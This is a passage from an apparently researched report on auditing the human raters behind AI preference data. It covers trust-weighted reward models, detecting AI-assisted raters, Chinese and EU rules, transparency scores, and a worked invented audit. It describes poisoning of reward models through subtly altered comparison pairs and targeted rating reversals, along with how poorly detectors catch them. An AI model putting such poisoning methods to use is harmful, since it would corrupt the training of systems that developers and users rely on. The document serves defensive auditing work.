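A newer approach applies the idea to preference comparisons. The usual loss for a reward model has no variable for who the rater was, and Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add one:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ( αₖ (r(A) − r(B)) ).

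Here αₖ is the trust in rater k, which the program learns along with the rewards. If A scores 2 points higher than B, a rater with a trust of 1 has an 88% chance of choosing A. With a trust of 0, the chance is 50%, so the model learns nothing from the rater's choices. With a trust of −1, the chance is 12%, and the model learns from the opposite of the rater's choice.

This method needs no overlap items, only an identifier for each rater. In synthetic tests where most raters were reliable, it correctly identified whose ratings to trust and whose to reverse about 99% of the time. On four simulated control tasks with some hostile raters, it also did better than methods that ignore who gave each rating. But these tasks had a defined goal. In a chatbot's training data, a negative trust score might belong to a saboteur or to someone from a group with unusual tastes, and automatically reversing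 the ratings of someone from that group would be much worse than ignoring them. An auditor could instead read a sample of work from raters with low or negative scores.

### How reviewers look for AI-assisted rating

Cox obtained instructions for the people who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects. The instructions forbid AI-detection software, including GPTZero, because "They are not reliable." The signs reviewers look for include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and the instructions tell them to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Reviewers must not tell raters why they are under suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide. They also may not use AI themselves, even to translate or correct their comments.

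The research mostly supports the advice about software and patterns. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) compared AI-written answers with human answers from before 2020, which predate modern chatbots. Existing detectors did well when a model had simply generated an answer to each question, but little better than chance when an AI agent had imitated one respondent throughout a survey. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of real people, the best existing detectors caught an average of 12.0% of these agents, while a simple method that looked at patterns across all of a respondent's answers, such as how much their length varied, caught 27.7%.

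That is still a low rate, and the method did worse than existing detectors on the shortest survey. It also needs several written answers from each person, so it can't check raters who only click. Raters who justify every comparison in a sentence or two, as they did for the NVIDIA dataset, would supply hundreds.

Human readers are fairly good at spotting AI use, at least by people who aren't trying hard to hide it. In Xu and Malkin's study, activity logs or participants' own admissions also pointed to 80% of the people whom two readers suspected. The readers passed 11 people whom that evidence flagged and suspected 6 whom it didn't. Without a definite record of who used AI, nobody can tell which method was right in those cases.

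### False accusations

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still flag mostly honest people. Suppose 90 of 1,000 raters use AI, close to the rate on Prolific, and the pattern method performs as it did on surveys. It would flag 25 of the 90 AI users and 46 of the 910 honest raters, so nearly two thirds of those flagged would be honest. With a stricter threshold that flags 1% of honest people, the method caught 15.5% of the AI agents. Among these 1,000 raters, it would then flag 14 AI users and 9 honest raters.

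A second, independent test would help a great deal. If it also had a 5% false-alarm rate, only two or three of the 46 innocent people would fail both. But the tests may not be independent, because the same innocent trait can make someone fail both. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes investigating apparent bots in online surveys and finding that they were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. They were not ideal participants, but a vendor would have been wrong to call them bots. An honest rater with limited English might write in a similar way.

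Withholding the reasons for suspicion makes the check harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for accused raters to defend themselves. Someone who drafts answers in a separate editor could explain the pasted text, but only if told that pasting was the problem. A fair compromise would be to let raters appeal to someone outside the project who can see the evidence, perhaps with a short supervised rating session.

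Reviewers need testing too. One contractor told Cox that when colleagues share an example and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes. That may mean the suspicions are correct, or that people who look for AI all day see it everywhere. A vendor could find out which by giving reviewers some work it knows people wrote and some it knows came from AI. Vendors also need to be careful with gold items. If a vendor sets the 20-item test every week and dismisses anyone who fails once, it will lose about one in eight of its raters who are 95% accurate in a year.

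### Searching the data for deliberate poisoning

A careful saboteur may pass every check on raters, so a developer can also examine the comparisons themselves. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested an attack of this kind on image generators. They made pairs of images, subtly altering one image in each pair to mislead a reward model, and showed 120 of the pairs to three people. The majority preferred the altered image in 92% of pairs and noticed something odd in under 1%. Because the attack didn't require anyone to lie, no check on the raters could have caught it.

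The researchers then tried six statistical detectors, with thresholds set to flag 5% of clean pairs. The best detector based on a reward model's scores found 8.6% of the poisoned pairs. The best of all six, which looked for unusual images, found 23.8%, but this may overstate how well it works, because the poisoned images came from a different generator than most of the clean ones. Three of the six did worse than flagging pairs at random. With thresholds set to flag 1% of clean pairs, all six found less than 7% of the poisoned pairs.

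Even with the best result, a developer would have to read many clean pairs to find the poisoned ones. If 2,000 of 100,000 pairs were poisoned, the detector would flag about 476 of them along with 4,900 clean ones. Ordinary false ratings may be easier to find than poisoned pairs, since a specialist who reads both responses can often see that the rater chose the wrong one.

Looking inside the reward model seems more promising. In *SAFER*, Shi and colleagues trained a second network to break the reward model's internal activity into 16,384 features, each responding to a particular kind of content. They identified 32 related to safety and used them to score each comparison. The score is higher when the winning response activates the safe features more than the losing response does, and the unsafe features less. A low score suggests that the rater chose the less safe response.

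The researchers removed the lowest-scoring 4% of the comparisons, about 4,100 pairs, and trained new reward models on the rest:

| Removed | 1B model, safety score | 3B model, safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 4% at random | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| 4% with the lowest scores | 94.2 | 96.5 |

That reduced the larger model's error rate by almost a third. Scores for ordinary chat also rose slightly. Removing up to 10% didn't improve safety further, probably because the method began to discard unusual but correct comparisons.

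Shi and colleagues cleaned a public dataset but did not plant false ratings in it and count how many the method found, so the method's detection rate for sabotage is unknown. The method could also fail where false ratings dominate a topic, because the reward model being inspected would have learned from them.

The scores become more useful when a developer can match them to raters. If 4% of all comparisons have low scores, a rater who judged 500 should have about 20 of them. If a rater had 60, it would be worth checking whether the vendor had given them harder material, and then reading the 60 comparisons.

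## What must developers record about raters, and what do they publish?

A developer can trace suspicious comparisons to the people who made them only if it has a record of who rated what. China has a national standard for such records, while European law mentions labelling only briefly. Most of what the public knows about raters is what companies have chosen to publish.

### China's standard for rating work

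The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so companies don't have to follow it unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it mandatory. China's binding rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, already require developers to train raters and spot-check their work, but in much more general terms.

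The drafters included a state cybersecurity centre, police research bodies, universities, and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. Some companies that an auditor might assess therefore helped write the test.

The standard is for whoever organises the raters, either a vendor or the developer. It explicitly covers preference comparisons, but only those used as training data. It does not cover people who rate a finished model only to evaluate it.

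Before starting work, raters must train in the rating rules, the software, data security, how to check quality, and typical safety risks, with example cases. They then take an examination on the relevant laws, the rules, the software, data security and how to recognise unsafe content. Only those who pass may rate, and the organiser must keep a record of the examination. Raters must retrain and retake the examination periodically or after a major change in the rules, and anyone who fails loses permission to work, at least temporarily.

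Re-examining raters after a major rule change would give an auditor a record of when each rater learned the new rule. That would help the auditor tell whether ratings changed because of the new instructions or because raters changed their opinions. But the standard sets no pass mark, minimum number of questions, limit on retakes or period for keeping the records. It also doesn't require raters to be tested on the subject they will judge, so someone could qualify to rate medical answers without any test of medical knowledge.

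The standard divides the work among four roles. Raters produce the ratings, reviewers check them, adjudicators make and record the final decision when raters disagree, and supervisors spot-check everyone else's work. The same person can't be both rater and reviewer on one task. Ratings that the adjudicator does not approve are discarded or redone.

When a rater leaves, or loses permission to work because of a safety problem, the organiser must withdraw their access to the software and data. It doesn't have to recheck the person's earlier ratings.

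The rating platform has to log what its users do in enough detail to trace the history of the data. When someone corrects a rating, the organiser must record the original and corrected versions, who made each one, and when. These records would supply most of a label log. The main omission is the version of the instructions the rater was following, which an auditor could partly reconstruct from the dates.

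### When a batch has to be thrown away

Each item of safety data, which is meant to make the model's responses safer, needs approval from at least one reviewer. If more than 5% of the safety items fail the check, the organiser must discard the batch. For all other data, people must spot-check each batch. Inaccurate items must be rated again, but if the check finds illegal or harmful content, the organiser must discard the whole batch.

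The 5% limit applies to the failures that reviewers find, which may be far fewer than the failures that exist. Suppose 80 of 1,000 safety ratings are false and reviewers catch half of them. The measured failure rate is 4%, so the organiser keeps the batch. It corrects the 40 false ratings it knows about, and the other 40 go into training. Those 40 are 4% of the batch, whereas in the *SAFER* experiment an attacker who could choose the comparisons did serious damage with 0.5%.

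A limit for the whole batch can also hide a problem with one type of risk. The standard recommends at least 200 items for each main type of safety risk. If all 40 known failures concerned one risk with 200 items, a fifth of the data on that risk would have failed, but the batch would still pass.

Reviewers also have a reason to be lenient when the 51st failure would make their employer lose the batch. An auditor with the failure rates for many batches could check whether an unusual number fall just below 5%.

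The rule for other data depends heavily on the size of the spot check, which the standard does not specify. If 20 items in a batch of 10,000 are illegal, a check of 100 random items has about an 82% chance of missing all of them.

### How an assessor reaches a verdict

The standard's last chapter sets out how an assessor should test compliance. It groups the requirements under four headings: the platform, the rating rules, the people, and the checks on finished ratings. Each group has a list of methods, a list of expected results and a verdict. These are some of the pairs that matter most for an audit of raters:

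| Requirement | What the assessor does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Reads the examination content and looks for each current rater's record of passing | Every current rater has passed |
| Activity logs | Inspects the logs, then carries out some typical actions on the platform | Logs show the time, person and action, and have recorded the test actions accurately |
| Separate review | Compares task assignments with the platform's own work records | Different people rated and reviewed |
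| Adjudication | Compares the adjudicator's records with the platform's | The adjudicator settled the disputes, and the ratings were handled accordingly |
| Withdrawal of access | Checks the accounts of people who left or lost permission | The organiser withdrew their access promptly |
| 5% limit | Compares the checking records with the platform's | The organiser discarded every batch over the limit |

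Testing the logs is probably the strongest of these methods, because the assessor creates the events and knows what the log should contain. Comparing two sets of records is also useful, since a vendor that invents an assignment file would have to alter the platform's records to match. Many of the other methods consist of reading documents that the organiser supplies. A statement in those documents that every current rater has passed an examination could be true even if the examination was impossible to fail.

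Each group gets a single yes-or-no verdict on whether it meets the requirements. A vendor that lost some of its task-assignment records would get the same verdict on its people as one that never examined anyone, so a client should ask for the finding on each requirement.

The standard recommends that safety items make up at least 3% of the data. The assessor checks this share, but the result doesn't affect the verdict because the list of expected results doesn't mention it.

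### What the 2024 draft had, and what both versions lack

An earlier draft, issued for comment in April 2024, would have been more useful in several ways to an auditor of raters than the final text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the draft as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

The draft had a clause on selecting annotators, its word for raters. It would have required organisers to choose the most qualified people for each role and keep a record of how they chose them. In the final version, the clause is about assigning tasks. Organisers must still match people to roles by ability, but the record they must keep is of who received which task. An auditor could learn from it that someone was a reviewer, but perhaps not why. Even the draft clause wouldn't have required figures on how many people applied and failed, because it was about filling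 roles.

The draft also had assessors pick raters at random, test them by interview or written questions on their training and the rating rules, and then look at their work. The final version has no such test, which would have exposed an examination that was too easy or that someone else had taken for the rater.

Two other changes weaken the safeguards. The draft allowed only authenticated people to use the rating tools, which might have made it harder to rent out an account, but the final text has no equivalent clause. The draft also barred anyone from holding more than one role on the same task. The final text bars anyone only from being both rater and reviewer, so a reviewer could also adjudicate a dispute about their own review.

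CSET points out that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that portrays China unflatteringly. The final standard takes its list of risks from a companion standard on generative AI services. A rater who marks accurate criticism of the government as unsafe may therefore be following the instructions correctly. An examination record shows that the rater learned this definition, so it is poor evidence that they would judge safety well for a developer with a different one.

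Neither version includes a test of whether the raters represent any population. The final text says that safety data should be representative, but only in the sense of covering the main types of risk. The standard also sets no agreement statistic and doesn't require overlap items. When an organiser uses overlap, an auditor can roughly estimate agreement from the adjudication records. For example, if 6,000 overlap items had two raters each and the raters disagreed on 900, their agreement was 85%. This works only if the organiser sent every disagreement to an adjudicator and recorded the total number of overlap items.

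### European law and the international standard

The EU's AI Act deals with labelling most directly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 10 requires providers to manage annotation and labelling properly, and Annex IV requires them to document their labelling procedures. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, Annex XI requires developers to describe how they obtained and selected their data, but it doesn't mention raters.

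Developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's documentation form asks what methods and resources they used to annotate data. But developers give this information to regulators on request and don't have to publish it. They could also fill in the form without giving raters' test results or demographics, or how often raters agree with each other.

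Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, confirm that the Act requires little public disclosure from these developers. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document. The Act does require a public summary of training data, which Wan and colleagues expect to make companies more open. That summary may include little about raters, because a developer could describe where its data came from without describing the people who judged it.

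Seven of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed the whole code by late 2025. xAI had signed part of it, and the other five, including Meta, had signed none of it. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026, so the index came too early to measure their effect.

ISO/IEC 5259-4, an international standard published in 2024, gives guidance on data quality in machine learning, including how to organise the labelling of training data. It is also voluntary, so an auditor can fairly criticise a developer for departing from it only if the developer claimed to follow it or a contract required it.

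### Checklists for people used in evaluations

The Chinese standard does not cover people who only evaluate models, but researchers have proposed reporting checklists that cover some of them. STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting the results of AI evaluations, starting with tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. If people graded the model's answers, developers following STREAM should describe the graders and how they worked.

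Wei and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for human baselines, which are the scores of people who take the same test as a model. They checked 115 existing baselines against it and found shortcomings in how researchers had set them up.

Human baselines need the same scrutiny as ratings because the choice of people can reverse a conclusion. Suppose specialists would score 60% on a test, non-specialists would score 30%, and a model scores 50%. If half the people the developer recruited as specialists are non-specialists, the baseline drops to 45% and the model appears to beat the experts. An auditor would need the recruitment file to find the error, because the published scores would look normal.

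### Three questions about raters in the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Three of the indicators in the 2025 edition concern new data that people create or label for the model, which includes preference comparisons:

| Indicator | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| Sources | The five largest sources of this data, such as an in-house team or a named vendor |
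| Instructions | What the developer told each of those sources to do |
| Working conditions | Pay, any country where at least a quarter of the workers are, and labour protections |

The answers would help an auditor, but they leave out most of what an audit of raters needs. None of the three indicators covers how the company selected its raters, whether they passed a test, how often they agreed, or how many it removed. The instructions indicator covers what the developer gave the vendor, which may differ from what the raters saw. A company with 20% of its raters in each of five countries wouldn't have to name any of those countries.

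A developer can earn a point without knowing much about its raters. The scoring rules, for example, award the point for working conditions to a developer that discloses it doesn't know what they are. In the 2024 edition, several developers disclosed that they used no human labour to create their data.

The three indicators belong to a group of 12 on how companies acquire their data. Wan and colleagues report the percentage of the 12 that each company met, which limits how many of the three it can have met. The last column shows the exact number where it is clear, and otherwise the range that percentage allows.

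| Company | Data-acquisition indicators met, out of 12 | Indicators on raters met, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 2 or 3 |
| Writer | 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Google | 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each | 0 to 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 |

AI21 Labs probably met all three. It missed one point, which was likely the sources of its licensed data, since Wan and colleagues report that only IBM disclosed those. At least five of the 13 companies met none of the three, and at least eight missed one or more. Wan and colleagues list Meta's instructions for creating data among the areas where its disclosure got worse.

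The index itself depends on human judgment. Two members of the team independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs and disagreed on 138, an agreement of 89.4%. They didn't publish a chance-corrected figure, but one can be estimated. Companies' scores rose by an average of about 10 points, to about 41 out of 100, after they responded to the first results, so the scorers must initially have awarded about 31% of the points. If both awarded points at that rate, they would have agreed 57% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.75. That is good for this kind of work, and the scorers discussed each disagreement before settling on a score.

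### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, the centre that houses the index, explains why Anthropic scored zero on the three indicators. The report covers Claude 4, released in 2025. Anthropic said it gets human-generated data from internal teams and various outside vendors. It didn't name the vendors, describing further details as "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property".

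The system card for Claude 4, which Anthropic published with the model, gives a little more detail. It says that workers on data platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model behave badly. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe working practices. Its contract terms require vendors to meet minimum wellbeing standards for crowd workers.

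An auditor could check some of this, such as whether a vendor accepted the wellbeing standards and, from payroll records, whether it followed any terms on pay. But the card gives no pay rates or locations, so the scorers withheld the point for working conditions, even though they found the information on labour protections significant. They also withheld the point for instructions because they couldn't tell whether Anthropic still used the rating instructions it had published in earlier research.

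The description also leaves unclear whether the same people compared outputs for training and carried out the safety evaluations. If they did, those evaluations would be less independent.

OpenAI disclosed even less about its o3 model. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the answer to all three questions is "Not disclosed". The o3 system card mentions only that users, "human trainers and researchers" provided or generated some of the training data. But in 2022, OpenAI published the number of raters behind InstructGPT, how it screened them, how often they agreed and some of their demographics.

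Both models date from the first half of 2025, and the companies have released several since, so current system cards may contain more. Neither result shows that the company managed its raters badly, because a developer could keep excellent records and publish none of them.

### Did companies really become more secretive?

The average total score in the index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but much of the fall comes from changes to the index rather than from less openness.

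Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators for the first time, partly to demand more useful information. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same, and 55 were new. The index also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and their average score was 21.5.

A comparison of the same companies gives a smaller fall. For eight of the nine companies scored in both years, Wan and colleagues report the size of the change:

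| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | +31 |
| Writer | +16 |
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

These changes average −5.75 points, about a third of the headline fall. The score of the ninth company, AI21 Labs, also fell slightly. Even the smaller figure reflects both real changes in disclosure and stricter indicators. Scores also depended on who wrote the reports. Companies wrote their own in 2024, but in 2025 the index team had to write those for Anthropic and Mistral from public sources. Reports written by the team scored about half as much, on average, as those written by companies, though the companies that declined to write a report may also have been the less open ones.

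Some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues found facts that a company had disclosed in 2024 but withheld in 2025, such as who supplied OpenAI's computing power. But the change in the average score is weak evidence of whether companies disclosed less about raters, because only three of the 100 indicators concern raters and the team rewrote most of the index. The low scores in 2025 are much better evidence of how little the public could learn.

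### Reasons for secrecy, and private disclosure

Anthropic gave the same reason, protecting its competitive position and intellectual property, for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google was more specific, warning that details of its training data and its sources could help people poison the data, and that figures on computing power could help competitors reverse-engineer its models. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing training data, an explanation companies are less likely to volunteer.

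The reasons for secrecy are stronger for some records of raters than for others. The full rating instructions describe the behaviour a developer wants from its model, so a competitor could learn a good deal from them. Dishonest raters could use a list of gold items to pass the checks, and a saboteur who knew which vendor handles questions about weapons would know where to apply for work. It is much harder to see how anyone could exploit the share of candidates who passed a test, the agreement between raters on each topic, or the number of people removed for cheating. Publishing a low agreement figure might embarrass the developer, but it wouldn't create a security risk.

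Keeping vendors' names secret also offers limited protection. Thousands of contractors know which platform they work for, some have guessed or learned who the client is, and journalists have published several of the names. A determined saboteur could probably infiltrate a vendor even if the developer didn't publish its name.

The developer can disclose the records that really are sensitive privately, as the researchers who proposed the 2023 list of audit items recommended. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can read the instructions, see the gold items and learn the vendors' names without passing them to competitors or raters. This answers most of the objections about trade secrets and poisoning. An auditor can still leak or lose documents, but could reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises and taking away only notes and statistics.

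A developer that doesn't know where its raters live or what they earn can't tell an auditor, even privately. It would first have to change its contract with the vendor to get that information.

Private disclosure also leaves the public dependent on an auditor whom the developer has usually chosen and paid. Developers could sensibly publish the statistics that nobody can exploit and give the rest only to the auditor. IBM's full marks on data acquisition show that a company can disclose its sources, instructions and working conditions to everyone. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have their own reasons to ask how a supplier built its model. It also reported a total cost of about $10 million for its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model. A company that has spent far more on a leading model has more to lose by publishing its instructions, but that doesn't justify withholding its raters'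 pass rates.

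## How does an auditor get from the records to a finding?

An auditor reaches a finding by testing a specific claim against records that different people keep. In this section's invented example, a developer trained a reward model on 100,000 preference comparisons from 200 raters, who judged 500 pairs each between April and June, with one rater per comparison. One vendor supplied the raters. The developer has hired an outside auditor and promised access to its unpublished records.

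### Fixing the scope

The auditor starts by turning the developer's claims into statements that a record could contradict. "We use highly qualified raters" is too vague to fail. These claims could fail:

- every rater passed an identity check and scored at least 32 out of 40 on the qualification test before rating anything;
- every rater worked from the instructions in force that day;
- the raters made the judgments themselves, honestly and with reasonable care.

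The auditor also writes down the sample sizes and thresholds before seeing any results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends this because it stops auditors from adjusting their criteria to fit early results. The proposal would also let auditors widen the scope when something unexpected turns up. An auditor can do both by reporting which tests they planned and which they added later.

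The scope should name any topic where a few false ratings could do real harm. If 2,000 of the comparisons concern drug doses, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 300 from the whole dataset would include only about six of them. The auditor therefore draws a separate sample from that topic.

### Securing the label log

The auditor copies the whole label log before anyone knows which ratings will be in the sample. They calculate a hash of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the contents, and send the hash to both companies. If the vendor later produces a different version of the log, its hash won't match the one the auditor sent.

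Next, the auditor enters a few trial ratings and checks whether the log records them correctly, a method included in the Standardization Administration of China's standard. A program can then search the log for missing values and oddities, such as two ratings by one person in the same second.

A clean log may still be incomplete. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, states in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. If the vendor had deleted every row belonging to a rater it dismissed for cheating, the remaining rows could all be correct. The auditor should therefore sample the developer's training file, which contains the ratings that reached the model, and trace each sampled rating back to the vendor's log.

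### Tracing 300 ratings to their sources

For each of 300 randomly chosen ratings, the auditor looks for the rater's code, the date of the identity check, the date and score of the qualification test, and the version of the instructions on the rater's screen. If any of these is missing or wrong, the rating counts as a fault.

If the auditor finds no faults in a sample of 300, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%, as with the identity checks described earlier. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of that size would contain no faults only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

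Missing documents can change that figure considerably. The PCAOB says auditors should ordinarily count an item they can't test as a failure, and should ask why they couldn't test it. If the vendor had lost the test scores for three of the 300 ratings, the upper limit would rise from 1% to about 2.6%. An auditor who left those three out would still report a limit of about 1%, despite the missing records.

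A limit of 1% is also too high to rule out sabotage, since targeted reversals of 0.5% did serious damage in the *SAFER* experiment. If 0.5% of the ratings in this dataset are false, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%.

Doubling the sample to 600 would cut that chance to about 5%. But both figures assume that the auditor would recognise a false rating when they saw one. Tracing can't identify false ratings, because the records of a saboteur who passed every test would show nothing wrong.

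Having other people rate the same 300 comparisons again wouldn't help much either. If they differ from honest raters a quarter of the time, the auditor should expect about 75 differences even without sabotage. False ratings at a rate of 0.5% would add less than one more, on average. The auditor has a better chance of finding sabotage by checking each rater separately, because a saboteur's false ratings all carry the same rater code.

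### Matching the log against payments

A program can compare every rating with the payment records, so the auditor doesn't need to sample them. Suppose the records contain 100,000 comparisons and the vendor pays $2 for each. They should have cost $200,000, but the payroll shows $212,000, enough for another 6,000 comparisons. The most likely explanation is that the developer discarded some early batches, which the auditor can check against the list of discarded work. If there is no such list, someone may have removed ratings without recording the removal.

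The auditor also finds that the 200 rater codes are paid through only 193 accounts, because eight codes share one account. The eight could be a family, a small agency or one person with eight identities. Whoever controls these codes supplied 4,000 comparisons, or 4% of the data, but an auditor who looked at each code separately would see eight people who supplied 0.5% each.

A payment that matches the log does not prove that the account's owner did the rating. If the owner rents the account to someone else, the vendor still pays the owner and the records still match.

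### Rating a sample again

The auditor now draws 20 comparisons from each rater, 4,000 in all, and gives them to independent people who should never have worked for the vendor. They follow the same instructions as the original rater but don't see that rater's answer. At five minutes per comparison, the work takes about 333 hours.

Suppose honest raters disagree with the independent raters on 25% of comparisons, which is close to the 27% disagreement among InstructGPT's raters. Suppose also that one saboteur reverses a random half of their ratings. The saboteur would disagree with the independent raters on 25% of the unreversed ratings and 75% of the reversed ones, or 50% overall.

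The auditor flags anyone with at least 10 differences out of 20. For a rater who differs with probability p, the chance of a flag is

P(flag) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 comparisons differ. The chance is 59% for the saboteur and 1.4% for an honest rater. With 199 honest raters, that means about three false alarms. A lower threshold catches the saboteur more often but flags more honest people:

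| Differences needed for a flag | Chance of flagging the saboteur | Honest raters flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 3 |
| 9 | 75% | 8 |
| 8 | 87% | 20 |

With a threshold of 10, this test has a 99% chance of flagging a rater who reversed every rating. A rater who reversed one in ten would differ on 30% of comparisons and have only a 5% chance of being flagged. That rater would add 50 false ratings to the dataset, which matters little unless they are all on one sensitive topic. For each sensitive topic, the auditor should therefore draw 20 comparisons per rater from that topic alone.

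### Why a flag should start an inquiry

Most of the people this test flags will be honest. With one saboteur in the pool and a threshold of 10, only about one flag in six belongs to the saboteur. In a pool of 200 honest raters, the test would still have a 94% chance of flagging at least one.

The PCAOB treats a false alarm as less serious than a missed fault, because further work ordinarily leads the auditor to the right conclusion. This holds only if someone does that work. If a vendor simply dismissed every flagged rater, most of those dismissed would have been flagged by chance.

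The next step is to draw 100 fresh comparisons from each flagged rater. The original 20 shouldn't count again, because the auditor flagged these raters for having unusually many differences in them. With a new threshold of 38 differences, the chance of a flag is 99% for the saboteur and 0.3% for an honest rater. If the first round flagged four raters and the second finds 23, 26, 31 and 52 differences, the three below the threshold were probably flagged by chance in the first round.

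A larger sample won't clear an honest person with unusual tastes. Someone who differs from the independent raters on 40% of comparisons has a 24% chance of being flagged in the first round and, if flagged, about a 70% chance of being flagged again in the second. The auditor should therefore read the disputed comparisons and separate those with a checkable answer from those that depend on taste.

The rater with 52 differences could be a saboteur or someone who was guessing. If a rater would choose the better response with probability q, and reverses half of their choices at random, they end up choosing it with probability

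0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5,

whatever q is. Their ratings look exactly like coin tosses, so no amount of re-rating could tell the two apart. The effect on the reward model is also the same, and the developer should remove this person's 500 ratings in either case. But the auditor can't accuse them of sabotage without evidence of intent, such as messages, an admission, or reversals concentrated on one topic.

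If the auditor finds evidence of fraud, the audit has to expand. The PCAOB says that discovering fraud ordinarily requires considering the implications more broadly than discovering an error does. The auditor would check other accounts on the same device, the person's work on other projects, and how reviewers came to approve the suspect work.

### When the records disagree

Suppose the log shows that another rater, number 117, typically took 12 seconds to compare two answers that take five minutes to read. Yet this rater agreed with colleagues on 90% of overlap items from a calibration exercise before the project, when most people managed 75%. It would be a mistake to let the good figure cancel the bad one. A careless rater should be fast and disagree with others, so high agreement makes guessing less likely, but it makes some other explanations more likely:

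| Possible explanation | What the auditor should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| Copying a chatbot | The rater matches one chatbot's choices almost every time, including its mistakes |
| Copying a colleague | The rater matches one colleague far more than the others, and always answers later |
| Using a shortcut | The rater nearly always picks, for example, the longer response |
| Easy items | Other raters were also quick on the same items |
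| A faulty clock | Long gaps separate one submission from the next |

The auditor can put rough numbers on this by multiplying odds. Suppose 10% of raters copy, so the odds are 1 to 9. If fast work with high agreement appears among 40% of copiers and 2% of other raters, the odds rise by a factor of 20:

(1 / 9) × (0.40 / 0.02) ≈ 2.2, or a probability of 69%.

That is plenty to justify an inquiry, but far too little to justify an accusation. The auditor then finds that rater 117's submissions were about five minutes apart. Suppose 5% of copiers who show the fast pattern would leave such gaps, compared with 60% of non-copiers who show it:

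2.2 × (0.05 / 0.60) ≈ 0.19, or a probability of 16%.

The most likely explanation is now that the clock started only when the rater opened the answer form. All of these percentages are guesses, and an auditor should try others to see whether the conclusion changes. Each new piece of evidence must also add new information. Fast work and a low monitored time count as only one sign if both come from the same clock.

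### Interviewing raters in confidence

The US Government Accountability Office's *Requirements* divides evidence into physical, documentary and testimonial. Testimony, or what people tell auditors, can provide leads that no other source offers, but auditors generally consider it the least reliable evidence for establishing facts, according to Graduate School USA's *The Different Types of Evidence in Auditing and Legal Contexts*.

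Written statements by an organisation's staff also count as testimony. A signed letter from the vendor saying that it verified every rater is therefore weak evidence, as is a rater's complaint. The auditor should look for records to support either one.

In the invented audit, the auditor interviews 25 people: the four flagged raters, rater 117, and 20 others drawn at random, including some who have left. Including random raters gives a better picture of the pool. It also protects the people under suspicion, because the vendor can't infer from an invitation that someone was flagged. If a tenth of the pool belonged to a chat group that shared answers, the 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one member, though that person might not mention it.

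The auditor contacts raters outside the vendor's messaging system and pays them for their time. Many contracts forbid raters to discuss their work, so both companies should first waive that rule in writing. Questions about particular events are more useful than general ones because they give the auditor something to check. For example, a rater who is asked "What did the instructions on your screen say about long answers in May?" may have kept a screenshot.

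Suppose three of the 25 say that reviewers told them to prefer longer answers, although the written instructions don't. The auditor can search the reviewers' comments and test whether raters under those reviewers chose longer answers more often than raters under others. If they did, the auditor can base the finding on the comments and the ratings without identifying anyone who spoke.

### Wording the finding

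The wording of a finding should tell the reader how strong the evidence is and which question it answers. In an audit of staffing levels at a federal agency, GAO (2026) called the data "sufficiently reliable for our purposes". The phrase is useful because it ties reliability to a purpose. In the invented audit, the clock is reliable enough to show which instructions were in force when someone submitted a rating, but not how long they spent reading.

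Here are findings of three strengths:

| Strength | Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A random sample traced to independent records | "We traced 300 randomly chosen ratings and found no faults. We are 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 100,000 ratings came from someone who lacked a verified identity or a passing score, or who used outdated instructions. This test cannot detect a qualified rater who lied." |
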